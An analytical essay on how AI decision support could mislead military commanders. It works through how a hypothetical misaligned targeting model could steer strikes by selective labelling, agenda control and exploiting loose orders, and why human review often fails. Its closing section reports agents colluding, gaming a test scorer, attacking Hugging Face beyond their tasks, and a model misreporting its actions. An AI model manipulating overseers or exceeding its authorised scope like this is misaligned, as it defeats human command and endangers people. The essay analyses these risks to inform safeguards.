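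The method works because the commander would not have attacked an unlabelled radar anyway. The model therefore loses nothing by labelling 40 radars harmless, and doing so makes its label on the other 60 credible enough that the commander attacks them. Curation can also protect targets. Suppose 60 of 100 lorries carried ammunition. If the model labelled 39 of those 60 "probably harmless", along with the 40 harmless lorries, the commander would not attack any of those 79. Strikes would fall from 60 under truthful labels to 21.

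When the commander's starting belief is below the standard for a strike, selective labels can raise the strike rate to at most that belief divided by the standard, here 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 per cent. If the commander sees only a 1 per cent chance that a building is a legitimate target, the same standard limits strikes to 2 per cent of such buildings. Selective labels therefore have the most effect when the commander is already seriously unsure.

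### What the result assumes

This example assumes that the commander has no other source of information, that the model always knows which radars are hostile, and that both start from the same estimate that 30 per cent of them are. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* covers cases where the two sides start from different beliefs. A commander who thought that only 20 per cent of the radars were hostile would put the chance that a flagged radar was hostile at 37 per cent and hold fire.

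The example also assumes that the model follows a rule the commander knows. A misaligned system is unlikely to announce its rule, but the example does not overstate the danger on that account. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, when the listener is rational and understands the persuader's behaviour, a persuader who can commit to a rule does at least as well as with any other form of communication. So 60 strikes is the most the model could get from such a commander. A commander who wrongly took every flag as proof could attack all 100 radars, at least until somebody checked the results.

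The plan is also fragile, because the flags bring the probability to exactly 50 per cent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent listener does what the persuader prefers. If the commander privately required 51 per cent, the 60 flags would produce no strikes. The model could leave a margin by flagging only 20 harmless radars, which would raise the probability to 60 per cent and still produce 50 strikes. But it would need a good idea of the commander's standards. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a new prosecutor who does not know how likely guilt is, and an experienced judge who does. A newly installed model might be in a similar position to the prosecutor, although it would learn a good deal from a log of which recommendations officers had accepted.

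Stricter standards leave less room for curation. Robertson studies a judge who loses more from convicting an innocent person than she gains from a correct verdict. If the loss is twice the gain, Robertson's payoffs imply that she will convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.75. A commander with that standard would order at most 40 strikes, and one who required 0.9 would order at most 33. An army can adopt such a standard without understanding the software, but will find it hard to keep when its own people are in danger.

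These calculations require a clear question, such as whether a radar is hostile. A contributor to *Bayesian persuasion*, an online discussion of persuasive AI, expects that listing the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. Nobody can calculate the most that a hundred small omissions could change a general's view of a campaign.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner accurately, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The system's recordings show a scheduled flight climbing steadily inside its air corridor, but several of the crew thought they were watching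 an Iranian F-14 fighter descend towards them.

The mistake began when a sailor's console briefly displayed an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, although Aegis recorded only the airliner's own code. The sailor had kept the console's range setting on Bandar Abbas, the airfield the airliner had just left, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. The sailor announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large shared screen. One officer stood up and told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this.

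Another sailor then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, though that sailor's own console should have shown it climbing. The large screens could not show altitude, and the captain's chief adviser on air threats passed on the reports without checking the console in front of him. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, cited medical experts' idea of "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress reject data that conflict with what they expect.

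The system's numbering of contacts could also mislead operators. Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The software then switched to 4131, the number another ship had given the same aircraft. Less than three minutes later, a British ship's entry used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have seen the wrong aircraft, and one operator did call up that number for five seconds. It is unclear whether this contributed to the false reports.

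The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. If Crowe was right, a better display might not have saved the airliner.

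The mistake also spread beyond the ship. The altitude in the situation report that Vincennes sent to its headquarters contradicted the ship's own recordings. Crowe first said publicly that the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci later promised to change how critical information was displayed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

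Nobody on the ship was trying to deceive the captain. The case shows that a commander who acts on information selected by other people or programs can be misled even when the system contains accurate data. This is not a reason to stop using AI to inform commanders, since software that announced "climbing" at the right moment might have helped.

### Checks on a curated picture

A second source of information can greatly reduce the influence of the model that labels radars. Suppose a patrol aircraft's crew, working without the model, identifies radars correctly 80 per cent of the time. Of the 60 flagged radars, 30 are hostile and 30 are harmless. The crew would label 24 of the hostile radars and 6 of the harmless ones as hostile. The commander would attack only those 30, so strikes on harmless radars would fall from 30 to 6.

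A model that knew about the crew could respond with two grades of warning. The commander would act on a strong warning whatever the crew said, and on a weak one only if the crew agreed. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method for listeners with their own information gives a maximum of about 43 strikes that the model could get, of which 17 would hit harmless radars. The second source still helps, but less than it would against a model that did not expect it.

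The source also has to be independent. Vincennes told its headquarters that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and asked for agreement to fire. Headquarters agreed, provided the ship gave a warning first, but had no time to verify the identification. The aircraft carrier USS Forrestal reported that it was tracking the same contact, which confirmed that an aircraft was there but not what type it was. Stanford FSI argues that human oversight may be illusory if people rely on the same inputs as the machine. A patrol crew would lose some of its independence if the model also chose where the crew flew.

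Access to raw data helps only if people have time to use it. The captain of Vincennes usually relied on operators who were better trained to read the consoles, which was sensible in a battle. Headquarters staff have more time, but they can't read everything that Maven processes, so they could inspect a random sample of what the software left out. If 5 per cent of the discarded items were important, a sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A person, rather than the model, would have to draw the sample from the original sensor files.

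Rival analysts need a way to reach the commander before a strike. The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and tracked the same airliner. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft no threat because of its path, its lack of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. He then turned to another aircraft, and Vincennes fired about a minute later. A headquarters could require its staff to hear from a second analyst before a strike, but this would take time, and a second analyst using the same model might miss the same things. Different headquarters could also compare the pictures they receive, which would make it harder for a model to show each of them something different.

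Later events can expose a selective system fairly quickly. If a model's stated accuracy were 80 per cent but only half of its flags were right, checking about 20 of them would usually reveal the difference. But a strike may destroy the evidence, and inspecting the targets that commanders attacked gives no information about those that never appeared on the map.

Older kinds of paperwork could help investigators compare the dashboard with what units say happened. Terrill reports that ODIN replaces the manual process for after-action reviews and situation reports, but the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) still tells active units to send after-action reports to the service's training command within 30 days. Units in combat must also send a chronology to the service's historians every month. These documents come too late for an urgent decision,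 and the comparison would work only if units did not copy their accounts from ODIN.

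## Human approval of plans written by AI

Even a commander with an accurate picture may approve a plan that software wrote without having any real say over it, which is de facto delegation. A high approval rate doesn't prove it, since a good planning system would deserve most of its approvals. What matters is whether the approver would have stopped a bad proposal, and that depends on five conditions:

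1. Time. The approver has long enough to examine the proposal before it takes effect.
2. Independent information. The approver can check the main claims against a source that the planning system does not control.
3. Real alternatives. The approver can choose another workable plan, including one that the system did not write.
4. Competence. The approver knows enough to recognise a fault.
5. Freedom to refuse. The approver can say no without damaging their career.

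Failing even one of these tests can make human approval an ineffective check. An expert with plenty of time and good imagery may still approve a doubtful target if refusing would mean losing their job.

Suppose the model that values destroying radars for its own sake proposes both a list of 40 targets and a plan for the three-week campaign against the invader's supply route. The tests are harder to pass for the plan than for the list.

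| Test | List of 40 targets | Three-week campaign plan |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A few minutes may be enough for a simple target | Reviewers need hours or days to compare the parts |
| Independent information | Recent images of each target | Forecasts of losses, fuel use and enemy moves, which nobody can check yet |
| Real alternatives | Strike something else, or nothing | The staff may need days to write another plan |
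| Competence | An analyst who knows the type of target and the law | Specialists in flying, supply, intelligence and ground fighting, who each know one part |
| Freedom to refuse | Dropping one target delays little | Rejecting the plan may delay the whole operation |

Many of a plan's faults lie in how its parts fit together. A day's order with 300 sorties contains 44,850 pairs, and checking each pair for ten seconds would take about 125 hours. Most pairs don't matter, but a reviewer has to know which ones do. If the model has moved 15 sorties from bridges to radars, each of the 15 may be a good mission on its own, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time may miss the shift.

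An army could measure how much authority it has delegated to an AI in practice by planting faulty proposals among the AI's real ones and removing them before anyone acted on them. If reviewers caught 6 of 20, the other 14 would have gone ahead despite the requirement for human approval. The test would not measure how well reviewers catch kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

### The arithmetic of review

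The time available for each proposal is easy to calculate:

minutes per proposal = reviewers × minutes each reviewer works ÷ proposals

The table assumes that each reviewer works 12 hours a day.

| Proposals a day | Reviewers | Minutes for each proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 14.4 |
| 1,000, each read by two people | 20 | 7.2 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.4 |

These are upper limits, because they leave no time for meals, meetings or finding the right image. They are also averages, and proposals in a war tend to arrive in bursts.

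If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 20 reviewers working 12 hours a day can check 480 plans, leaving 520 of the 1,000 unread. The commander can add 22 reviewers, let the backlog grow or accept a shorter check. Accepting a shorter check is the easiest choice in wartime, and reviewers can start shortening their checks without being ordered to.

### Agenda control

Agenda control is power over which options a decision-maker can choose from. Unlike selective information, it works even if the decision-maker has a complete and true description of every option offered.

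Suppose there are seven possible plans. The commander's only goal is to cut the supply route, and the model's only goal is to destroy radars. Each plan has a score for how much it would help cut the route, and each would destroy a certain number of radars.

| Plan | Value to the commander | Radars destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 2 |
| B | 80 | 4 |
| C | 70 | 7 |
| D | 60 | 12 |
| E | 40 | 20 |
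| F | 20 | 6 |
| G | 10 | 5 |

A commander who saw all seven would choose A. The model presents only D, F and G and describes each one honestly. The commander compares them freely and correctly picks D as the best of the three, so the model gets 12 radars instead of 2.

The commander can also reject all three and use a plan that the staff wrote by hand, which limits what the model can get. If the staff could write a plan worth 75 in the time available, the model could do no better than offer B, with 4 radars. If their plan would be worth only 55, the model could get D accepted. If they were so out of practice that their plan would be worth 30, it could get E accepted, with 20 radars. The model's power over the agenda therefore grows as the staff lose the ability to plan without it.

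### How often people follow wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias have mostly tested simple judgements. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether it was right.

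People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 19 per cent for those least familiar with AI, 29 per cent in the middle of the range and 22 per cent for the most familiar. These figures include people who switched to the right answer, so they measure reliance rather than error. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. An officer who doubts their own ability may likewise rely on the software most when they are least able to check it.

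In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent.

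Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and her co-authors estimate that in rounds with wrong advice, 8.3 per cent of cadets' answers and 18.2 per cent of the public's followed it, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. These estimates are more useful for judging how often people would approve a bad proposal.

Both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, according to the paper. That may be an overestimate, because the count may include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The 516 trials for cadets are close to the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524).

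The results are encouraging about young officers, but Kahn and colleagues cannot show that military training explains the difference between the cadets and the public, because they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. Participants also wrote down their own answer before they saw the machine's, an advantage that reviewers of plans often lack. Someone who starts from a finished draft is more prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Amoroso and colleagues suggest that anchoring may help explain why people conform to AI targeting advice.

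A misaligned model with a good record would be especially hard to stop. The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly been tested extensively, against 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. It is sensible to trust a tested adviser more, but a misaligned model that behaved well in tests would earn the same trust. Kahn and her co-authors also cite a 2016 review which concluded that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. After months of good drafts, officers could therefore be less likely to notice the first bad one.

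They describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It still provides little evidence about campaign plans, because an aircraft is either friendly or hostile, while a plan may have no single right answer and a bad plan may take weeks to fail.

### Trials of AI-written plans

The U.S. Air Force has run a series of tests, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), of software that writes courses of action. It held three in 2025 and gave developers about two weeks to build their tools.

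| Trial | People alone | AI tools | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | No figure published | Average decision time fell about sevenfold | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Some AI options would not have worked |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Under one minute | 48% of human options viable; 97% for the best tool |

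The sevenfold figure comes from an Air Force researcher quoted in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*.

The task in DASH 2 was to match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, who helps lead the programme, said that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The faults were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, rates the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts could be right, because the people presumably made mistakes too.

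An officer who spent two minutes checking each of the ten AI options would need 20 minutes, longer than the people took to write their three. The officer would have more options but would not save any time.

*How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The tools also ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. An officer who looked at only the top three solutions to a problem would leave about 297 unread, so the ranking would determine which ones the officer considered.

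DASH 3, in September 2025, produced the most impressive result and has the most caveats. American, Canadian and British personnel had to plan across several domains at once, for example by rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best AI tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the humans' plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trial, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The company with the best tool had also reworked the briefing documents and spreadsheets so that its software could use them. None of the tools was ready for real operations, and writing courses of action is only one of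 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

The result therefore does not show that AI plans twice as well as a trained staff. But if more than half of the options these people wrote were not viable, they might also have struggled to find faults in the software's options.

The published scores also do not rule out misalignment. An attack on a group of radars can be viable and tactically valid even if the commander needed those aircraft over the bridges. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, began as a sceptic but trusted the software more after seeing some drafts she called "about 80% solutions". It was reasonable for her to trust the quality of the drafts, but she was not judging the software's aims.

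The Air Force has since begun to combine the tools. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a two-week trial of software from the earlier sprints as part of a larger system. If software eventually performs all 13 steps, people may have fewer intermediate results to inspect before they receive the finished plan.

Language models can also write whole plans. *COA-GPT* (Goecks 2024), a paper from the U.S. Army's research laboratory, describes a system that gives a language model extracts from military doctrine along with text and images about the mission. The model drafts courses of action within seconds and revises them in response to the commander's comments. Researchers tested the system against an expert human and other AI methods in a version of the strategy game StarCraft II adapted for military scenarios.

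A commander who can send a plan back with comments has more control than one who only has an approve button, but is still working from the model's first draft. In a game, players also learn quickly whether a plan worked and can play again, whereas a commander has to approve a real plan before seeing any result.

### Gaza and Iran

Evidence from war is more relevant than evidence from games, but much less reliable. The best-known case is Israel's use of two systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel reportedly recommends buildings to bomb, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Amoroso and colleagues rely on investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call, which interviewed anonymous Israeli sources.

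According to those sources, automation raised the output of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. One said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Another said reviewers normally spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although the system was known to be wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At that pace, one reviewer could approve about 180 people an hour as targets, about 18 of them marked in error.

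If these accounts are accurate, the reviewers had too little time and a strong incentive to approve. Amoroso and his co-authors add that an operator who overrides the software may take personal blame if the decision turns out badly, while one who follows it can blame the machine.

The Israeli military disputed this description in April 2024. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, also think the account of decisions made in seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

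Their version would make the commanders more clearly responsible, but it does not show that people examined each case closely. A commander who sets a confidence threshold makes one human decision that covers thousands of people, and the software determines who falls above or below the threshold. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records of how long reviewers took and how many proposals they rejected.

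The 2026 campaign against Iran raises the same problem. Reports agree that AI sped up targeting, and the American commander said that people made the final decisions. NDTV's *AI That Edits Your Photos Now Drops Bombs From Sky* reports that Maven prepared more than 1,000 strike options and that people carried out the strikes manually, but it gives no source. Manual strikes would show that a person released the weapons, but not that anyone had examined the targets carefully.

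Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in April that it remained unclear whether analysts could properly assess AI recommendations. It also cited documented targeting errors in the campaign but did not show that AI had caused them. The Pentagon has apparently not published how many reviewers there were or how many hours they had. If 1,000 options had to be reviewed in six hours, 20 people could have given each option an average of 7.2 minutes of one reviewer's time, and 200 people could have given each 72 minutes.

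Legal minimums may not help much if they are too low. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. The 20 seconds that the source described in Gaza is four times that minimum.

### Whether AI frees time for judgement

Many officers and researchers expect AI to improve human decisions by taking over routine work. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that AI could ideally let people spend more time on higher-level choices, such as whether an attack complies with the laws of war. She agrees that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security, but adds that human intervention sometimes makes things worse. For example, when an F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the flight computer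 handles the launch more safely.

A catapult launch is a narrow, repeated task with an obvious measure of success, so the navy can learn when to trust the computer. Campaign planning offers far fewer chances to learn. Kahn's argument is stronger for the routine parts of a plan, such as calculating fuel needs or checking whether a missile has the range to reach its target.

DASH provides some evidence that AI could free time. Software that cuts the work from 19 minutes to one leaves 18 minutes for discussing the result, and Nguyen called the AI's drafts a "solid starting point". But the published results do not show how officers in a real headquarters would spend the time they saved. A commander could ask for 19 times as many plans, which would leave no extra time to discuss them.

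Armed forces can also use the efficiency of AI to cut staff. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Cutting staff also removes people who might have noticed a mistake. In Gaza, according to the anonymous sources, the army used the efficiency to produce more targets.

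A headquarters could get more judgement from the same 20 reviewers by dividing their time unevenly. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 daily proposals are routine and get two minutes each. The reviewers then have just over two hours for each of the other 100, instead of 14.4 minutes. This works only if people, or an unrelated program, decide which proposals are routine. A misaligned model that sorted its own work could label the 15 diverted sorties as routine.

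## Giving an AI subordinate a commander's intent

Mission command is a doctrine in which superiors state an operation's purpose and limits, and subordinates choose the method. The superior therefore approves a purpose before any plan exists, unlike an officer who can read a finished plan before approving it. If an army applied this doctrine to an AI, people would give the AI an order and often learn only afterwards how it had carried it out.

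The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the current manual for this doctrine, traces it to the German *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics", which grew out of reforms after Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. The reformers realised that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought that no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Under *Auftragstaktik*, a subordinate received a goal, resources and a deadline, and could depart from earlier instructions if the situation required it.

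The manual's American example is from April 1864, when the Union general Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up a Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources as far inland as he could. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman promised in his reply to keep the Confederates too busy to send troops against Grant, which showed that he understood how his campaign supported the other Union campaigns.

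Commanders give subordinates a commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. The Army wants it no longer than a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. Orders should also leave out anything the force commonly understands. Commanders can delegate their authority this way, but they remain responsible for what their subordinates do.

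### Seven conditions

The Army names seven principles that make mission command work. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four researchers, most of them at Australian universities, assesses whether six of the seven could apply to uncrewed systems.

| Condition | Among people | For an AI | Does it apply? (Hepworth and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Training and experience fit people for the task | The system passes tests in conditions like those of the mission | Not rated |
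| Mutual trust | Commander and subordinate rely on each other | People have good reason to rely on the system | No |
| Shared understanding | Both see the problem and purpose in the same way | The system can restate the purpose and predict what the commander would want | Yes, in a functional sense |
| Commander's intent | A brief statement of purpose and end state | Software turns the words into goals and limits | Yes |
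| Mission orders | Orders state results and omit methods | The system fills the gaps as an officer would | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | A duty to act within the intent when orders no longer fit | Permission to break some instructions for the sake of the purpose | Yes, within bounds |
| Risk acceptance | People weigh danger against benefit | Software estimates the odds, and people decide what a life or an hour is worth | Yes |

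Hepworth and colleagues reject mutual trust because a machine cannot trust its commander. The Army wants subordinates to trust their superiors because people who fear blame are reluctant to act on their own. That trust matters less for software, because designers can set how readily it acts. It is harder for the commander to trust the machine. Officers base their trust in people partly on character, which they judge by sharing danger and hardship with them. They can judge a model only by its behaviour, which may not reveal its aims.

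Shared understanding has a similar weakness. A model that restated Grant's purpose as well as Sherman did would have shown that it understood the purpose, but not that it would pursue it. Understanding its commander well would also help a misaligned model choose actions that looked acceptable.

Disciplined initiative gives a subordinate the most freedom. According to the manual, subordinates should consult their commander if there is time. If they cannot make contact, or an opportunity is about to pass, they must depart from orders that no longer fit the situation. If unsure whether to ask or act, they should act within the commander's intent. In July 1943 high winds scattered American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups cut communication lines and ambushed enemy troops wherever they landed, and German reports put their numbers at up to ten times the true figure.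 An AI following the same rule would have the most freedom when its commander was least able to see what it was doing.

### The case for extending the doctrine

Hepworth and colleagues want mission command to replace "meaningful human control", the usual standard in debates about autonomous weapons. They define that standard as direct oversight by a person who can intervene. Such oversight needs a steady radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it slows the machine to a human pace. It also fits poorly with the armed forces' practice of assigning responsibility through command.

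They illustrate the alternative with a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. The commander decides to evacuate the soldier on an autonomous ground vehicle, which proposes three routes. The commander picks the one that balances speed and cover, and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If changing route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

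Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down. It reports the change, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and is within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle is in a communications dead zone, so its message fails, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves, and the soldier reaches surgery.

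On a one-hour journey, the limit would be three minutes and the detour just over four, so the vehicle was surely right to keep going. But the order set no separate limit for detours out of contact, so the vehicle could have justified a much longer one in the same way. The vehicle also chooses its path within the approved route, so a misaligned vehicle could gain freedom by driving through a dead zone. A commander could reduce this risk by adding a rule for lost contact, such as turning back if a detour would add more than 15 per cent.

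In another of their examples, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in what its algorithm rewards. They warn that soldiers might mistake this habit for affection. The example also shows how a machine could acquire a preference that wasn't in its orders, although this one is harmless.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), an earlier proposal, would put more of the commander's decisions in writing. It borrows from medicine, where patients can sign advance care directives stating what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. A military "advance control directive" would authorise an autonomous system's actions before a mission. It is meant for operations too fast for people to follow, such as cyber defence, or too slow to hold their attention, such as undersea surveillance. Before signing, commanders would work with the system in trials and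 simulations, which could slow down the fast operations and speed up the slow ones.

This would let people decide when they have time to think, which is better than asking an officer to approve something in seconds. However, a doctor usually interprets a patient's directive, while an autonomous system would have to interpret the directive it was given by itself. The directive would also work best in situations that somebody had foreseen, and mission command exists mainly for unforeseen ones. Devitt does not specify the legal requirements, prohibitions or operating limits that a real directive would need.

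### A principal-agent problem

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when a principal delegates work to an agent who has different aims and knows things the principal does not. A homeowner who hires a builder has this problem, because the builder may prefer cheaper pipes and the homeowner cannot see inside the walls. The usual remedies are to watch the agent, reward good results and write a detailed contract.

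Mission command gives up much of this protection on purpose. The commander gives the subordinate authority because the subordinate knows more about the local situation, and then supervises less and leaves the order incomplete. The gaps let an honest subordinate serve the order's purpose, but they also let a misaligned one satisfy the wording while defeating that purpose.

Suppose a brigade of 400 vehicles has to withdraw over a river bridge before the invader arrives. An AI system manages the traffic and controls 20 drones that guard the bridge. At 7 a.m. the commander orders it to "keep the bridge usable until noon". The brigade crosses at 80 vehicles an hour, so everyone should be over by noon. At 9 a.m., with 160 vehicles across, a crack appears in the bridge.

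| Reading of the order | What the system does | Vehicles across by noon | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Slows traffic to 50 an hour, reports the delay and keeps guarding the bridge after noon | 310 | The last 90 cross by 1.48 p.m. |
| Literal | Closes the bridge so that the crack cannot spread | 160 | 240 are still waiting |
| Misaligned (values destroying radars) | Slows traffic to 50 an hour, sends 12 drones after radars and sends the other eight at noon | 310 | 90 are left without a guard |

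In all three cases the bridge could still carry traffic at noon, so every system would pass a test that checked only the bridge's condition. The literal system would be the easiest to catch, because drivers stuck in the queue would soon call headquarters. The misaligned system would manage the traffic exactly as the faithful one did. It could also explain the missing drones by reporting, perhaps truthfully, that the radars might have guided an attack on the bridge.

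A better order would be to keep the bridge usable and guarded until the whole brigade had crossed. This would correct the literal system and extend the guard past noon, but the misaligned system could still describe its hunt for radars as protecting the bridge. The commander could forbid the drones to go more than five kilometres from the bridge, but then a faithful system could not attack a gun shelling the crossing from eight kilometres away. Limits that restrain a misaligned subordinate also take useful freedom away from a faithful one, and the commander may not know which kind is at the bridge.

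In a simple economic model, delegation is worthwhile when the agent's bias is smaller than the principal's uncertainty. Suppose that when a commander sets the time for withdrawing the guard in advance, the time is typically wrong by 40 minutes. A subordinate on the spot knows the right time but prefers to leave 15 minutes early. The commander should delegate, because a 15-minute error is smaller than a 40-minute one. If the subordinate preferred to leave two hours early, the commander should set the time. This reasoning works only if the commander can estimate the bias, and a misaligned model may have shown none in testing.

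Under mission command, how much freedom subordinates get depends on the operation. The Army recommends tighter control for operations that need close coordination between units, and names river crossings as an example. An officer following the manual would therefore have grounds to give any subordinate at this bridge more detailed orders.

### Whether AI agents stay within their limits

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents hacking tasks from a test called ExploitGym. The instructions made clear that each agent should use only one specified vulnerability to break into its target. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face,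 a company that hosts AI models, even though their recorded reasoning showed that they recognised this as outside their assigned tasks.

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. A disciplined subordinate would have reported the problem. The agents instead looked for ways to fool the software that scored the test, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others.

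The 1,200 agents were a small share of the total, although the rest may never have found the message board. METR relied heavily on AI to analyse the records and warned that it could have missed errors. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Two months later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model acted beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that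 Jain found it hard to balance this persistence against staying within scope. Both articles draw on a Wall Street Journal report and give no failure rates.

Newer models are not necessarily worse at staying within their authorised scope. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did this better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Which model does better may depend on which limits the evaluators test.

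These results are only indirect evidence about military systems. The agents in the July incident were doing hacking tasks with some safeguards switched off, and about 95 per cent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A military vehicle could have narrower software and far fewer ways to act. The agents were also trying to pass a test, which is very different from pursuing a lasting plan to gain power.

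The balance Jain described is nevertheless close to what the Army means by disciplined initiative. Armed forces want subordinates who persist when a route is blocked, but they also sometimes give orders that nobody can carry out. They could test a system by giving it impossible orders in exercises and counting how often it reported that it couldn't carry them out instead of breaking the limits set for it.

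They would also need to stop a system quickly. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. At the bridge, a similar delay would let the system keep acting for half the morning.

### Human subordinates

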